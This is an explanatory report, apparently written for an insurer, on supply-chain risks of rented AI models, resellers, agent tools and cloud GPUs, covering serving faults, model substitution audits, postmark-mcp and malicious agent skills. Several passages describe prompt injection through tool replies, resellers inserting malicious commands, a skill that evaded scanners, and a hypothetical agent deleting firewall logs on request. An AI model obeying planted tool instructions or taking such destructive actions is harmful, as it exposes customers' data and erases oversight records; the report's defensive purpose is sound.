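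On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with TPUs (Google's AI chips) began to corrupt the models' text. The servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault lasted until 28 August for two Opus models and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

The remaining fault had the longest history and affected how models choose each token. A model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks from the likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token, because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and ranked different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a flaw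 in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong tokens, but only for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. The company does not say what share of requests was affected by this fault or by the corrupted text.

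Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks and tries them on a small group of servers first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The scores also varied too much by chance to show a small drop. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong, and the mix of symptoms did not point to one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

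The company has since replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, added a test for unexpected characters, and developed more sensitive evaluations. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in its status notice *Model output quality* (2025) that it had found the causes. Customers could not check the company's percentages, but its account is detailed and unflattering enough to be credible.

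A fixed model identifier did not protect customers, because the faults were in the systems around the model. Their exposure depended more on where they bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults affected neither service.

### Similar faults in 2026

OpenAI had a comparable problem in May 2026. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026) reports that the head of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, announced that two faults could explain about 48 hours of worse answers from GPT-5.5. OpenAI fixed them within a day of acknowledging the complaints but published no formal account, so customers don't know what the faults were or how many requests they affected. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* gives more detail about an earlier fault, an error in how Codex selected tokens that made answers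 switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

Anthropic had trouble again in March and April 2026, this time with Claude Code. Editor J reports that the company had lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, introduced a fault that made it lose its earlier reasoning, and added an instruction limiting the model's text between tool calls to 25 words. It reversed or fixed all three within weeks. Fortune (2026) found users who felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. Anthropic said the faults did not affect customers who called the model directly. A firm that builds its own application writes its own standing instructions, so it avoids some risks of a finished product.

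Faults that cause visible errors are much easier to handle. OpenAI (2026) explains that on 4 March 2026 one of its scheduling systems started a large batch of queued jobs at once and reduced the capacity available for models. Requests failed or slowed down for about half an hour. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot depended on one of the affected models, and GitHub's *Some OpenAI models degraded in Copilot* (2026) reports errors on about 30% of requests to that model. Everyone concerned could see the failure, and software can retry a failed request or send it elsewhere, but it cannot do that with an answer that is wrong but well written.

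### Substitution by the original provider

A provider may also answer with a different model on purpose. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* states that Codex traffic goes to the less capable GPT-5.2 when automated monitors detect signs of suspicious hacking activity. The policy is public, but users may not realise when it affects them. In *Ask HN* (2026), a user who had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex noticed slower and different replies on 12 February, and found GPT-5.2 named in the logs. At the time, OpenAI was still planning to add notices, according to a message quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) describes an in-product notice that was in place by late April.

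The insurer should therefore log the model name in every reply and raise an alarm if it changes. This takes almost no effort and catches any substitution the provider reports, but a dishonest seller can return the expected name.

### Testing whether a seller serves the advertised model

Resellers offer access to other companies' models, often at a discount or in countries where the original provider does not sell. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 17 unofficial sellers whose services appear in 187 academic papers, and tested three popular ones in depth. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% when bought from Google and about 37% through the resellers. Of 24 model services tested for identity, 11 did not match the advertised model's typical style of response, and three more deviated substantially. Such matching is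 probabilistic, and an unstable service can also lower a score. But whatever the cause, a drop of nearly 47 percentage points makes the resellers' medical results useless as a measurement of Gemini.

In the broadest recent audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 resellers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the real model usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed. They asked each question five times through the reseller and five times through the official service. They then compared the scores using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both services were equally accurate. One reseller's "Opus 5" got 88 of 125 answers right, against 124 for the official service, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

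The test flagged seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few resellers, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). A low price is a reason to test a reseller, but it does not prove substitution.

Wu and colleagues also measured how often their test would detect a seller that replaced only some answers. They mixed answers from the official model with answers from a cheaper one and ran 1,000 simulated audits for each mixture.

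| Advertised model and actual substitute | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, replaced by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, replaced by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, replaced by GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4% | 78% | 100% |

So a seller could replace a quarter of Astra's answers with those of Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, and almost always pass. The figures are probably optimistic, because the team chose the questions using the same substitute models. A flag doesn't prove substitution, since extra instructions or different settings can also lower accuracy.

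An audit soon goes out of date. When the team retested 35 combinations of seller and model 11 to 18 days later, five were no longer flagged and two were newly flagged. One seller that charged the official price matched the official Astra in the first round but fell 25 percentage points behind in the second. According to some of its answers, recent events had not yet happened, which suggests that some requests were going to an older model.

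The token counts also differed. For one question, the official service counted 36 input tokens, while three resellers counted more than 4,400. A reseller may have added hidden instructions or reported a false number. Wu and colleagues could compare the reported usage with the account balance at one of the three, and found that it had charged for the extra tokens. Checking a bill against the price list would not have revealed this, because the price per token was correct.

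#### A test for models with public weights

If the advertised model has public weights, an auditor can run a copy and compare. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, had to allow for the fact that honest sellers run the same model with different settings. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Their method scores every answer by how surprising its tokens are to the auditor's copy:

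z = (observed surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.

The auditor then finds the temperature at which the batch's scores average about zero. This removes most of the effect of an honest seller's settings, since those shift all the answers together. Answers from another model tend to stand out individually, so the auditor counts those with a z above 3. In one set-up, the auditor raised an alarm if more than five of 200 answers exceeded that threshold.

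The method's highest false-alarm rate was 6.9% across 26 services that appeared honest. With 200 requests, it detected a seller replacing 10% of answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Two older tests, recalibrated to tolerate the same honest settings, never detected this in the main short-answer set-ups. An audit cost less than $0.16 in model charges and took a few minutes on one GPU.

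But in one set-up, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. On long answers, the method detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute produced 25% of the answers. The method also does not work for models whose weights are secret, such as Claude or GPT-6.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) argues that an audit should keep working when the seller takes countermeasures. Neither of these studies tested that. A seller that recognises test questions could send only those to the real model, so a customer should mix the test questions with ordinary requests and change some of the questions from time to time.

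### Resellers that tamper or steal

A reseller can read and change everything that passes through it. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, bought access from 28 paid resellers and collected 400 free services. They connected an isolated AI agent to each and planted traceable credentials. Nine services, one of them paid, inserted malicious code into the instructions sent to the agent. Seventeen services used the planted Amazon cloud credentials, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet. Two of the nine inserted code only under certain conditions, so they would have looked safe in a short trial.

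*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) found most of these services through Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and left out enterprise services, so the 2% rate of tampering doesn't apply to resellers in general. Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers from sellers with English-language sites and ordinary card payments. But the researchers sent single, harmless requests without credentials, which gave a thief little reason to act. They did find four resellers that returned tool calls after the customer had switched tools off.

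Resellers also buy from other resellers, so a customer may be four firms away from the model and able to see only the nearest one. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, the customer has no way to verify that a tool call is the one the model produced. A signature from the original provider would solve this, but Liu and colleagues found no major provider that offered one. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes forwarding requests inside protected hardware that the reseller cannot read, but the reseller would have to cooperate.

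For now, the insurer can have its own software reject any tool call that isn't on a short permitted list. In laboratory tests by Liu and colleagues, a similar filter blocked every simple attack and wrongly stopped 1% of harmless commands. But an attacker who knew how the filter worked could always get around it, so avoiding unknown resellers is much safer.

### The Mixpanel exposure

Customers who buy directly from a well-known provider are still exposed to that provider's suppliers. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how customers used the website where they manage their access to its models. In November 2025 an intruder got into Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset that included details about OpenAI's customers. The attack began with a fraudulent text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025).

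OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers as the exposed data. The intruder did not get prompts, answers, passwords, keys or payment details. Mixpanel became aware of the attack on 9 November (SiliconANGLE gives the 8th) and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November, and OpenAI published its notice the next day. In December, OpenAI clarified that the exposure also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users.

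The dataset was useful mainly for fraud. An attacker who knows who manages the insurer's OpenAI account can send that person a convincing email asking for the key. The insurer can require a second login factor and have staff open the provider's website themselves instead of following links. OpenAI could have reduced the harm by sending Mixpanel a random identifier instead of a name and email address. After the incident, OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers.

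### How many test questions are enough

The best defence against silent faults is a fixed set of test questions that the insurer runs every day. It can take them from old claims whose correct answers its staff have agreed. Suppose that the assistant normally gets 90% right and the insurer wants to notice a fall to 80%. It accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day and wants a 90% chance of catching a real fall that day. The standard approximation for the number of questions is

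n = ((2.33 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.28 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8))² ≈ 147,

where 2.33 and 1.28 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 1% and 90%.

The insurer could use 150 questions a day and raise an alarm at 25 or more wrong answers, compared with the usual 15. That would give about three false alarms a year. It would catch a fall in accuracy to 80% on the first day about 87% of the time, and within two days about 98% of the time. The first-day rate is slightly lower than planned because the threshold has to be a whole number. With only 20 questions, the model would average two wrong answers normally and four after the fall, a difference that could easily occur by chance from one day to the next.

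A daily test of 150 questions still can't reliably detect small faults. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of requests, only about one of the 150 would have gone to the wrong server. Even if every misrouted answer had been wrong, accuracy would have fallen only from 90% to 89.3%, and detecting that reliably in a day would take about 23,000 questions. Checking all live answers works better for rare faults with a visible symptom, such as the Thai characters, which a simple program could have found. The insurer can also track refusals, answer length, token counts and how often claims handlers correct an answer.

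Before a planned change of model, the same questions can be used for regression testing, which means repeating old tests to see whether a change has made anything worse. Running both versions on the same questions makes small differences easier to see. Suppose the new version gets 12 questions wrong that the old one got right, and gets three right that the old one got wrong. The net loss is only 6 percentage points, but if the versions were equally good, a split at least this bad would occur less than 2% of the time. Staff should then read those 12 answers, because one wrongly rejected claim can matter more than several clumsy explanations.

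### Direct purchase and a tested second provider

The insurer should buy from the model's developer or a cloud company that the developer names as an authorised channel. As with the labelling firm, it should remove names and policy numbers that the task doesn't need, and it should never put passwords or keys in a prompt.

A second provider helps if the first has an outage or restricts access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that customers of certain models may temporarily lose access while OpenAI reviews suspicious activity. If each of two providers is unavailable 0.5% of the time and they fail independently, both are down at the same time for about a minute a month. But their failures may not be independent. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) reports overlapping outages at three rival services on 3 September 2026. None of the companies gave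 a clear cause. The services may share cloud or network suppliers, or users may have left one service and overloaded the next.

The insurer needs to test its backup model before relying on it. The backup may need different instructions, so it should regularly answer the same 150 questions and handle a small share of real requests. Its contract and data-protection checks must be in place beforehand. An automatic switch normally responds to errors and delays, so someone also needs the authority to switch models when the daily score falls. Claims handlers should also be able to look up a policy without any AI assistant.

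Some intermediaries reroute requests automatically. In July 2026, when a supplier's model kept returning errors, GitHub (2026) told Copilot users that it was rerouting their traffic. This reduces disruption, but a customer who has tested only one model needs to know whether rerouting has changed the model. Each reply should include the name of the model that produced it.

### Contract clauses for rented models

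A change-notice clause should cover new model names and also require the provider to give notice before it lowers numerical precision, adds standing instructions or starts routing requests to another model. Such a clause would not have prevented Anthropic's faults, because the company did not know that its changes had damaged the answers. For faults like these, the insurer's contract should require the provider to report quality problems within, say, two days of confirming them, and to list the affected dates and models so that the insurer can recheck claims.

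The contract should name the earliest date on which the provider may retire a version, and require several months' notice. The insurer needs that time to run the regression test, rewrite its instructions and repeat the test.

Service levels usually measure whether the service responds, so weeks of poor answers would count as full availability if they arrived on time. A promise of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, so OpenAI's half-hour fault in March would not have breached it even if every request had failed. The insurer should also insist on figures for its own account, since OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) notes that its published availability is an average over all models and customer tiers. A provider is unlikely to guarantee accuracy on a customer's test, but it may be more willing to let the customer leave without penalty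 if the score stays below an agreed level for a week.

A retention clause limits how long the provider keeps prompts and answers, and who may read them. Strict limits protect policyholders but can make faults harder to investigate, as Anthropic's limits on its engineers' access to conversations did in 2025. The insurer can keep its own logs and send the provider selected examples with personal details removed. A reseller's retention promise is nearly impossible to check, because secretly storing conversations need not affect the answers it returns.

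Subprocessors are the firms to which a provider passes customers' data. The contract should require a current list of them and notice of additions, and give the customer a right to object. These terms should cover firms that receive account details as well as those that receive prompts, or a firm like Mixpanel may fall outside them. The notice period for a breach should start when the subprocessor first suspects one, and a flow-down clause should require it to tell the provider promptly. If the period starts only when the provider receives the stolen dataset, it leaves out any earlier delay. OpenAI gave notice one day after receiving the dataset from Mixpanel, but more than two weeks after Mixpanel had noticed the attack.

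These clauses are useful only if the reseller is an identifiable firm. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of the 17 unofficial services, and four had already closed. The original provider's terms typically forbid such resale, so the provider is unlikely to owe the reseller's customers anything. An established reseller can promise to name every firm between the customer and the model, to substitute nothing without consent, and to refund tokens it cannot explain. The insurer can check some of this by sending a few identical requests to the reseller and the official service each month and comparing the token counts.

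## Tools connected to AI agents: the postmark-mcp package

A short list of permitted tool calls protects the insurer against a reseller that inserts its own commands, but not against a permitted tool that is itself malicious. An email tool called postmark-mcp worked as advertised until an update in September 2025 made it secretly send copies of users' emails to its publisher.

### Agents, tools and the Model Context Protocol

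In an AI agent, a model plans and carries out a task by using tools, without a person directing each step. The insurer's claims assistant is a simple agent because it fetches policies, checks the weather and adds notes to claim files.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents with tools. It is an open standard that dates from November 2024, according to JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025). An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to any AI application that follows the standard. Despite the name, it often runs on the user's own computer.

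Suppose the insurer adds a tool that lets its assistant email customers. It works in five steps:

1. The MCP server gives the AI application a list of its tools and the inputs each one needs, such as a recipient, a subject and a text.
2. The application adds this list to the text that the model reads.
3. When the model decides to write to a customer, it produces a tool call with the inputs filled in.
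4. The application passes the call to the MCP server, whose code sends the email with the insurer's key for its email service.
5. The server returns a short result, such as "email sent", which the application shows to the model.

The model sees the inputs and the result, but not the code that sends the email.

### One added line

Postmark delivers emails for other firms' software. It had an official MCP server on the code-sharing site GitHub but had not published it on npm, the main public repository of JavaScript packages. On 15 September 2025 somebody else put a copy on npm under the same name. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line that put an outside address in the blind-copy field, where other recipients cannot see it.

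Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* prints the code of a later version, in which the line affected ordinary emails but not those built from a template. The tool's list of inputs did not include a blind copy, and its success message gave only the intended recipient and the subject, so neither the model nor a person reading its reports would have noticed the copy.

The security company Koi found the line after its monitoring software flagged a change in the package's behaviour. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. When Koi contacted the publisher, he did not reply but deleted the package from npm. That prevented new installations, but copies already on users' machines kept forwarding emails. Postmark said it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package" and that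 its own service was unaffected. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had emailed.

The 15 harmless versions all appeared within about two days, so they can't have built much of a track record. Users more likely trusted the package because it had Postmark's name and, being a copy of Postmark's code, worked. Both Koi and Postmark nevertheless describe the harmless versions as a way of building trust, and Koi warns of tools that are legitimate for months before they turn malicious.

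The number of victims is unknown. The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total. Koi counted about 1,500 a week and guessed that 20% were in active use, which would mean 300 organisations sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. That estimate is probably too high, because one organisation may download a package many times and automated scanners also download new packages.

### What is new about agent tools

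Users gave postmark-mcp their emails directly, because an email tool cannot work without them, whereas the LiteLLM malware had to search a computer for secrets. The malicious behaviour of postmark-mcp was also hard to distinguish from its normal work, since both consisted of sending email through Postmark.

A tool can also influence the model through text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that tools can send instructions back to the model. It adds that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. The insurer's weather tool already carried this risk. Once the assistant can also send email, a planted reply could make it fetch a customer's policy through the records tool and send it to a stranger. (Postmark-mcp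 did not use this method. Its backdoor was ordinary code.)

The damage then depends on the agent's permissions, which are often those of its owner. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, explains that a malicious add-on can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to. The joint guidance describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. In that example, an attacker who takes over one minor tool can approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because they record the actions of a trusted agent.

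### Malicious add-ons in agent marketplaces

Many agents also accept skills, which are written instructions, often with scripts, for a particular kind of job. ClawHub is a marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that Koi had found 341 malicious skills there, 335 of which told users to install a supposed prerequisite that stole passwords.

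Other counts differ enormously, mainly because researchers used different methods. *Do Not Mention This to the User* and *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* counted only confirmed cases, while *Context Matters* collected the warnings from marketplaces' own scanners.

| Source (all 2026) | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | Skills on ClawHub that its audit judged malicious | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) |
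| Koi, 16 February | The same, after the marketplace had grown | 824 of more than 10,700 (under 8%) |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) | Skills whose malicious behaviour the researchers confirmed | 157, from a collection of 98,380 (0.16%) |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) | Skills confirmed by hand, with republished copies counted separately | 76, with many flagged skills still unchecked |
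| *Context Matters* (2026) | Skills that marketplaces' scanners reported as suspicious | 46.8% on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh, 6% on SkillsDirectory |

The scanner figures probably include many false alarms, and the confirmed figures leave out skills that nobody checked. Neither can be used to work out the chance that a particular skill is malicious, but together they show that a buyer shouldn't treat a marketplace listing as a sign of safety.

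A few large campaigns account for much of the total. *Do Not Mention This to the User* attributes 54.1% of the activity it observed to one actor. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub (86.3%) relied on a fake prerequisite. The insurer could therefore block most of the known attacks by forbidding agents and staff to install extra software that a skill lists as a prerequisite, though attackers would adapt if many firms did this.

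Scanning is less dependable. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the security firm AIR got a harmless test skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. By AIR's account, the skill reached 26,000 agents. A check at the time of listing also misses later changes. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, attackers have cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials, much as in the postmark-mcp case. One family of such skills had 1.7 million downloads by August 2026.

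### Flaws and accidents in connectors

In 2025, JFrog discovered a programming mistake in mcp-remote, a program that lets AI applications that support only local MCP servers use remote ones. When a user connects, the remote server supplies the address of a login page. The program opened this address without checking it properly, so a malicious server could use it to run commands on the user's computer. The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixed it.

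Plexal and GCSCC instead say that somebody "compromised and republished" the package with malicious files, which JFrog's original disclosure does not report. Plexal and GCSCC cite Docker's *MCP Horror Stories*, whose headline refers to an attack that compromised 437,000 environments. But Docker's text describes the same flaw as JFrog's disclosure, and 437,000 is the number of downloads. The difference affects which control to choose, because pinning an older version would have kept this flaw in place.

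Poor design can also expose secrets without an attacker. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) reports that Snyk examined 3,984 skills and found 283 (7.1%) that exposed keys, tokens or passwords in the text the model reads. With a rented model, those secrets go to the model provider and may end up in logs, and another tool could manipulate the model into repeating them. A safer tool keeps its key in its own settings, outside the text the model reads, as even postmark-mcp did.

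Excessive permissions make such accidents worse. The joint guidance mentions a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings instead of only the user's. It also describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has write access to the whole file system. In that example, a malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. A careless administrator could cause the same loss by making the same request.

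The insurer's records tool has a similar weakness, because its key lets it write to any claim file. If the model uses the wrong claim number, it may add a note to the wrong customer's file. A key that works only for the open claim would prevent this.

### Which controls would have stopped postmark-mcp

The joint guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information. The insurer's assistant already falls outside that advice because it reads customers' letters. The table applies the guidance's main controls to postmark-mcp and adds one more, fixing a tool's description, which is a natural extension of fixing its version.

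| Control | Effect on postmark-mcp | Where it helps more |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list of tools | Would have stopped it, if the reviewer had asked Postmark whether the package was official | Lookalike tools in general |
| Fixed tool version | Would have protected only users who had pinned version 1.0.15 or earlier | Malicious updates to established tools |
| Fixed tool description | None, because the description stayed the same | Tools that later add text to steer the model |
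| Narrow, short-lived permissions | Little, because the tool needed permission to send email | Stolen keys and accidental deletions |
| Limits on outgoing connections | None, because the copies left through Postmark's own service | Malware that contacts its own server |
| Human approval | None, because the tool added the hidden recipient after approval | Payments, deletions and system resets |
| Logs | Would have shown the copies later, in Postmark's records | Finding out what an agent did and which data it exposed |

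The approved list is the strongest control here, but only if someone checks each tool properly. The reviewer should start from the email company's own website instead of searching npm for its name. Such imitation has continued. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious and vulnerable packages, records another npm package that imitated an official MCP server, this time for the Postgres database.

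Before approving a new version, the reviewer should also send a test email and check the email service's record of it. Because version 1.0.16 added the hidden recipient to every ordinary email, this test would have exposed it in minutes. A three-day delay on new releases would have been too short, because Koi's report came eight days after the malicious update.

Pinning a tool to one version helps only if the software enforces it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that researchers disclosed in September 2026. Four major coding agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that the files they received matched it. The insurer can keep approved tools in its own store and check their hashes there, so that it doesn't rely on the agent for this check.

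Snyk advised victims to block the publisher's domain at the edge of their networks. This is sensible, but it would not have stopped the copies, because Postmark's servers delivered them. A better control would be for the insurer to run its own small program between the tool and Postmark. The program would hold the real key and reject any email with a recipient who is not in the model's tool call. If a person has to approve certain emails, the program could show that person the final message, including any hidden recipient.

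Approval works best for a small number of serious actions, because someone who has to approve 200 routine emails a day will soon stop reading them. The guidance suggests requiring approval for system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. It says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is needed.

The guidance also recommends checking agents' reports against independent system logs. Suppose the insurer's assistant sent 40 emails a day, each to one customer. With postmark-mcp installed, the assistant's log would have listed 40 recipients a day and Postmark's would have listed 80. A daily comparison would have revealed the copying on the first day, after at most 40 emails had leaked. If the insurer had waited for Koi's report, about 320 would have leaked.

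### Why there is seldom anyone to claim against

Postmark-mcp came with the MIT licence, which excludes warranties and liability much as the Apache licence does for free models. That exclusion might not protect somebody who stole emails on purpose, but a victim would still have to find the publisher, and the publisher would need enough assets to make suing worthwhile. Postmark's contract with its customers is also of little use, because Postmark didn't publish the package and its own service delivered the emails as instructed.

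Repositories and marketplaces generally present themselves as hosts, and their terms usually disclaim responsibility for what other people upload. Some, such as Skills.sh, only index skills stored in other people's repositories. A marketplace may quickly remove skills that are reported to it, as happened with all 157 skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, but removal does not clean infected computers or compensate anyone.

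The insurer is more likely to be compensated if it gets a tool from a company it already pays. It should ask for the contract to cover the tool explicitly, since a supplier may offer its connector under a separate free licence. The supplier can warrant that the tool sends data only to listed recipients, and promise notice before changing the tool's code, description or permissions. For the records tool, the contract should also let the insurer turn off automatic updates and test each new version before installing it.

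## Rented computing and chips: a container flaw and a broken hardware guarantee

The insurer's approved store, model proxy and email filter all run on computers, and many firms rent theirs from a cloud company. Suppose the insurer rents a server with graphics processors from cloud company A to fine-tune its letter-sorting model. Anyone who gains full control of that server can read the letters and alter the model.

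### How customers share a server

A graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits AI models. Its own memory holds the model's weights and the text the model is processing. A typical AI server has eight GPUs, and a cloud company can rent the whole server to one customer or divide it among several who don't know each other.

Containers keep those customers apart with little overhead, but all the containers on a server share one operating system. If one customer's program takes control of that system, the containers no longer keep customers apart. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, and a control program called a hypervisor separates it from the others. Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly than containers, but they give an intruder fewer ways to break out.

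Firmware is the built-in software below the operating system that starts the processors and other parts. Malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of all the software above it, so on a rented machine it could pass from one customer to the next.

### The flaw in NVIDIA's container software

A container can't use a GPU on its own because the GPU's driver belongs to the shared operating system, so NVIDIA's Container Toolkit connects them. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program with high privileges on the server. In 2025 this helper accepted some settings from the container itself, so a customer could prepare a container that made the helper run the customer's code. That code would run outside the container with full control of the server, including other customers' data and models.

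Nir Ohfeld and Shir Tamari of the security company Wiz demonstrated the flaw at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, in May 2025. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* gives 17 May as the date the flaw was reported to NVIDIA, while Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) gives 5 June. The initiative runs the contest, so the later date may be when it sent the formal paperwork. NVIDIA published a fix on 15 July, 59 days after the earlier date. Wiz published a working example of the attack two days later, which left customers little time to install the fix.

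NVIDIA rated the flaw critical, at 9.0 out of 10. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces the company's bulletin, which lists toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 as affected and 1.17.8 as the fix. Firms that couldn't update immediately could switch off the faulty helper. The bulletin also lists version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which manages the toolkit across many servers, as fixed. Wiz lists that version as affected, but NVIDIA's own bulletin is the better guide.

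Customers of AI cloud services were most exposed if the service let strangers run their own containers on shared GPUs. A firm with a server to itself was at risk only if it ran a malicious container image, for instance one that a programmer had downloaded. Keeping the server off the public internet made no difference, because the attack came inside the image. Wiz thought thousands of organisations might be affected, but did not count them. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the official record of the flaw, includes an assessment of 18 July that lists no exploitation. The assessment came one day after Wiz published its example, so it is weak evidence about later exploitation.

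Wiz had disclosed a similar container escape in the same toolkit the year before, and had used comparable flaws to reach customers' data at the cloud services Replicate and DigitalOcean. Wiz advises cloud companies to assume that containers will fail and to put at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, between customers.

### Encrypting data while the chip works on it

Even a well-built virtual machine doesn't protect the insurer from the cloud company, which controls the hypervisor and can normally read the server's memory. Encrypting stored files and network traffic doesn't solve this, because a processor has to decrypt data before working on it.

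Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The main processor gives each protected virtual machine its own temporary key and encrypts everything the machine writes to memory, so the data is readable only inside the processor. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA added a matching feature to its GPUs but has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) used experiments to piece together how it works in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Traffic between the processor and the GPU is encrypted, but the GPU holds data unencrypted in its own memory, which is in the same package as the chip and difficult to probe without destroying it.

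The GPU feature depends on Intel's or AMD's protection of the virtual machine, so a break in that protection undermines both. Neither protects availability, since whoever controls the server can turn it off.

### Attestation, step by step

The insurer can't see whether a distant server really has these protections switched on. Attestation is a signed statement from the chip about what is running. With an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, it works roughly as follows:

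1. During manufacture, each chip receives a secret that is unique to it. The chip maker can later vouch for signing keys that belong to that chip.
2. As the virtual machine starts, the processor records hashes of the software it loads. These are called measurements.
3. The insurer sends a new random number, so that nobody can answer with an old statement.
4. The processor produces a statement with the measurements, its security version and the random number, and signs it. The GPU produces a separate signed report about itself.
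5. A verification service checks the signatures. Intel offers one that checks the processor's statement itself, passes the GPU's report to NVIDIA's service, and returns both results together.
6. The insurer compares the measurements with the ones it expects. Only if they match does it send the key that decrypts the letters.

In a presentation, Intel (2024) lists what a valid statement proves: the virtual machine started from the expected software, later measurements are as expected, and the processor supports TDX and is fully up to date. It doesn't prove that the software is harmless, for the same reason that a signature doesn't prove a model is harmless.

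A statement can also fail for innocent reasons. NVIDIA warns that a repair that permanently disables faulty memory channels in some GPUs changes the GPUs' measurements, and that attestation then fails with certain driver versions. The insurer should withhold the key until the cloud company has explained the failure, so a harmless repair could stop the insurer's work for a day.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, with an independent colleague, showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat these protections cheaply. Their research, TEE.fail, is named after the "trusted execution environment", the general term for a protected area like this. They built a device that sits between a memory module and the rest of the server and records the encrypted traffic.

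*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack using equipment that cost under $1,000, built from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system, which the server's operator already has. It works because the memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data produces the same encrypted pattern each time. By watching for repeated patterns while the processor used a secret key, the researchers could work out the key.

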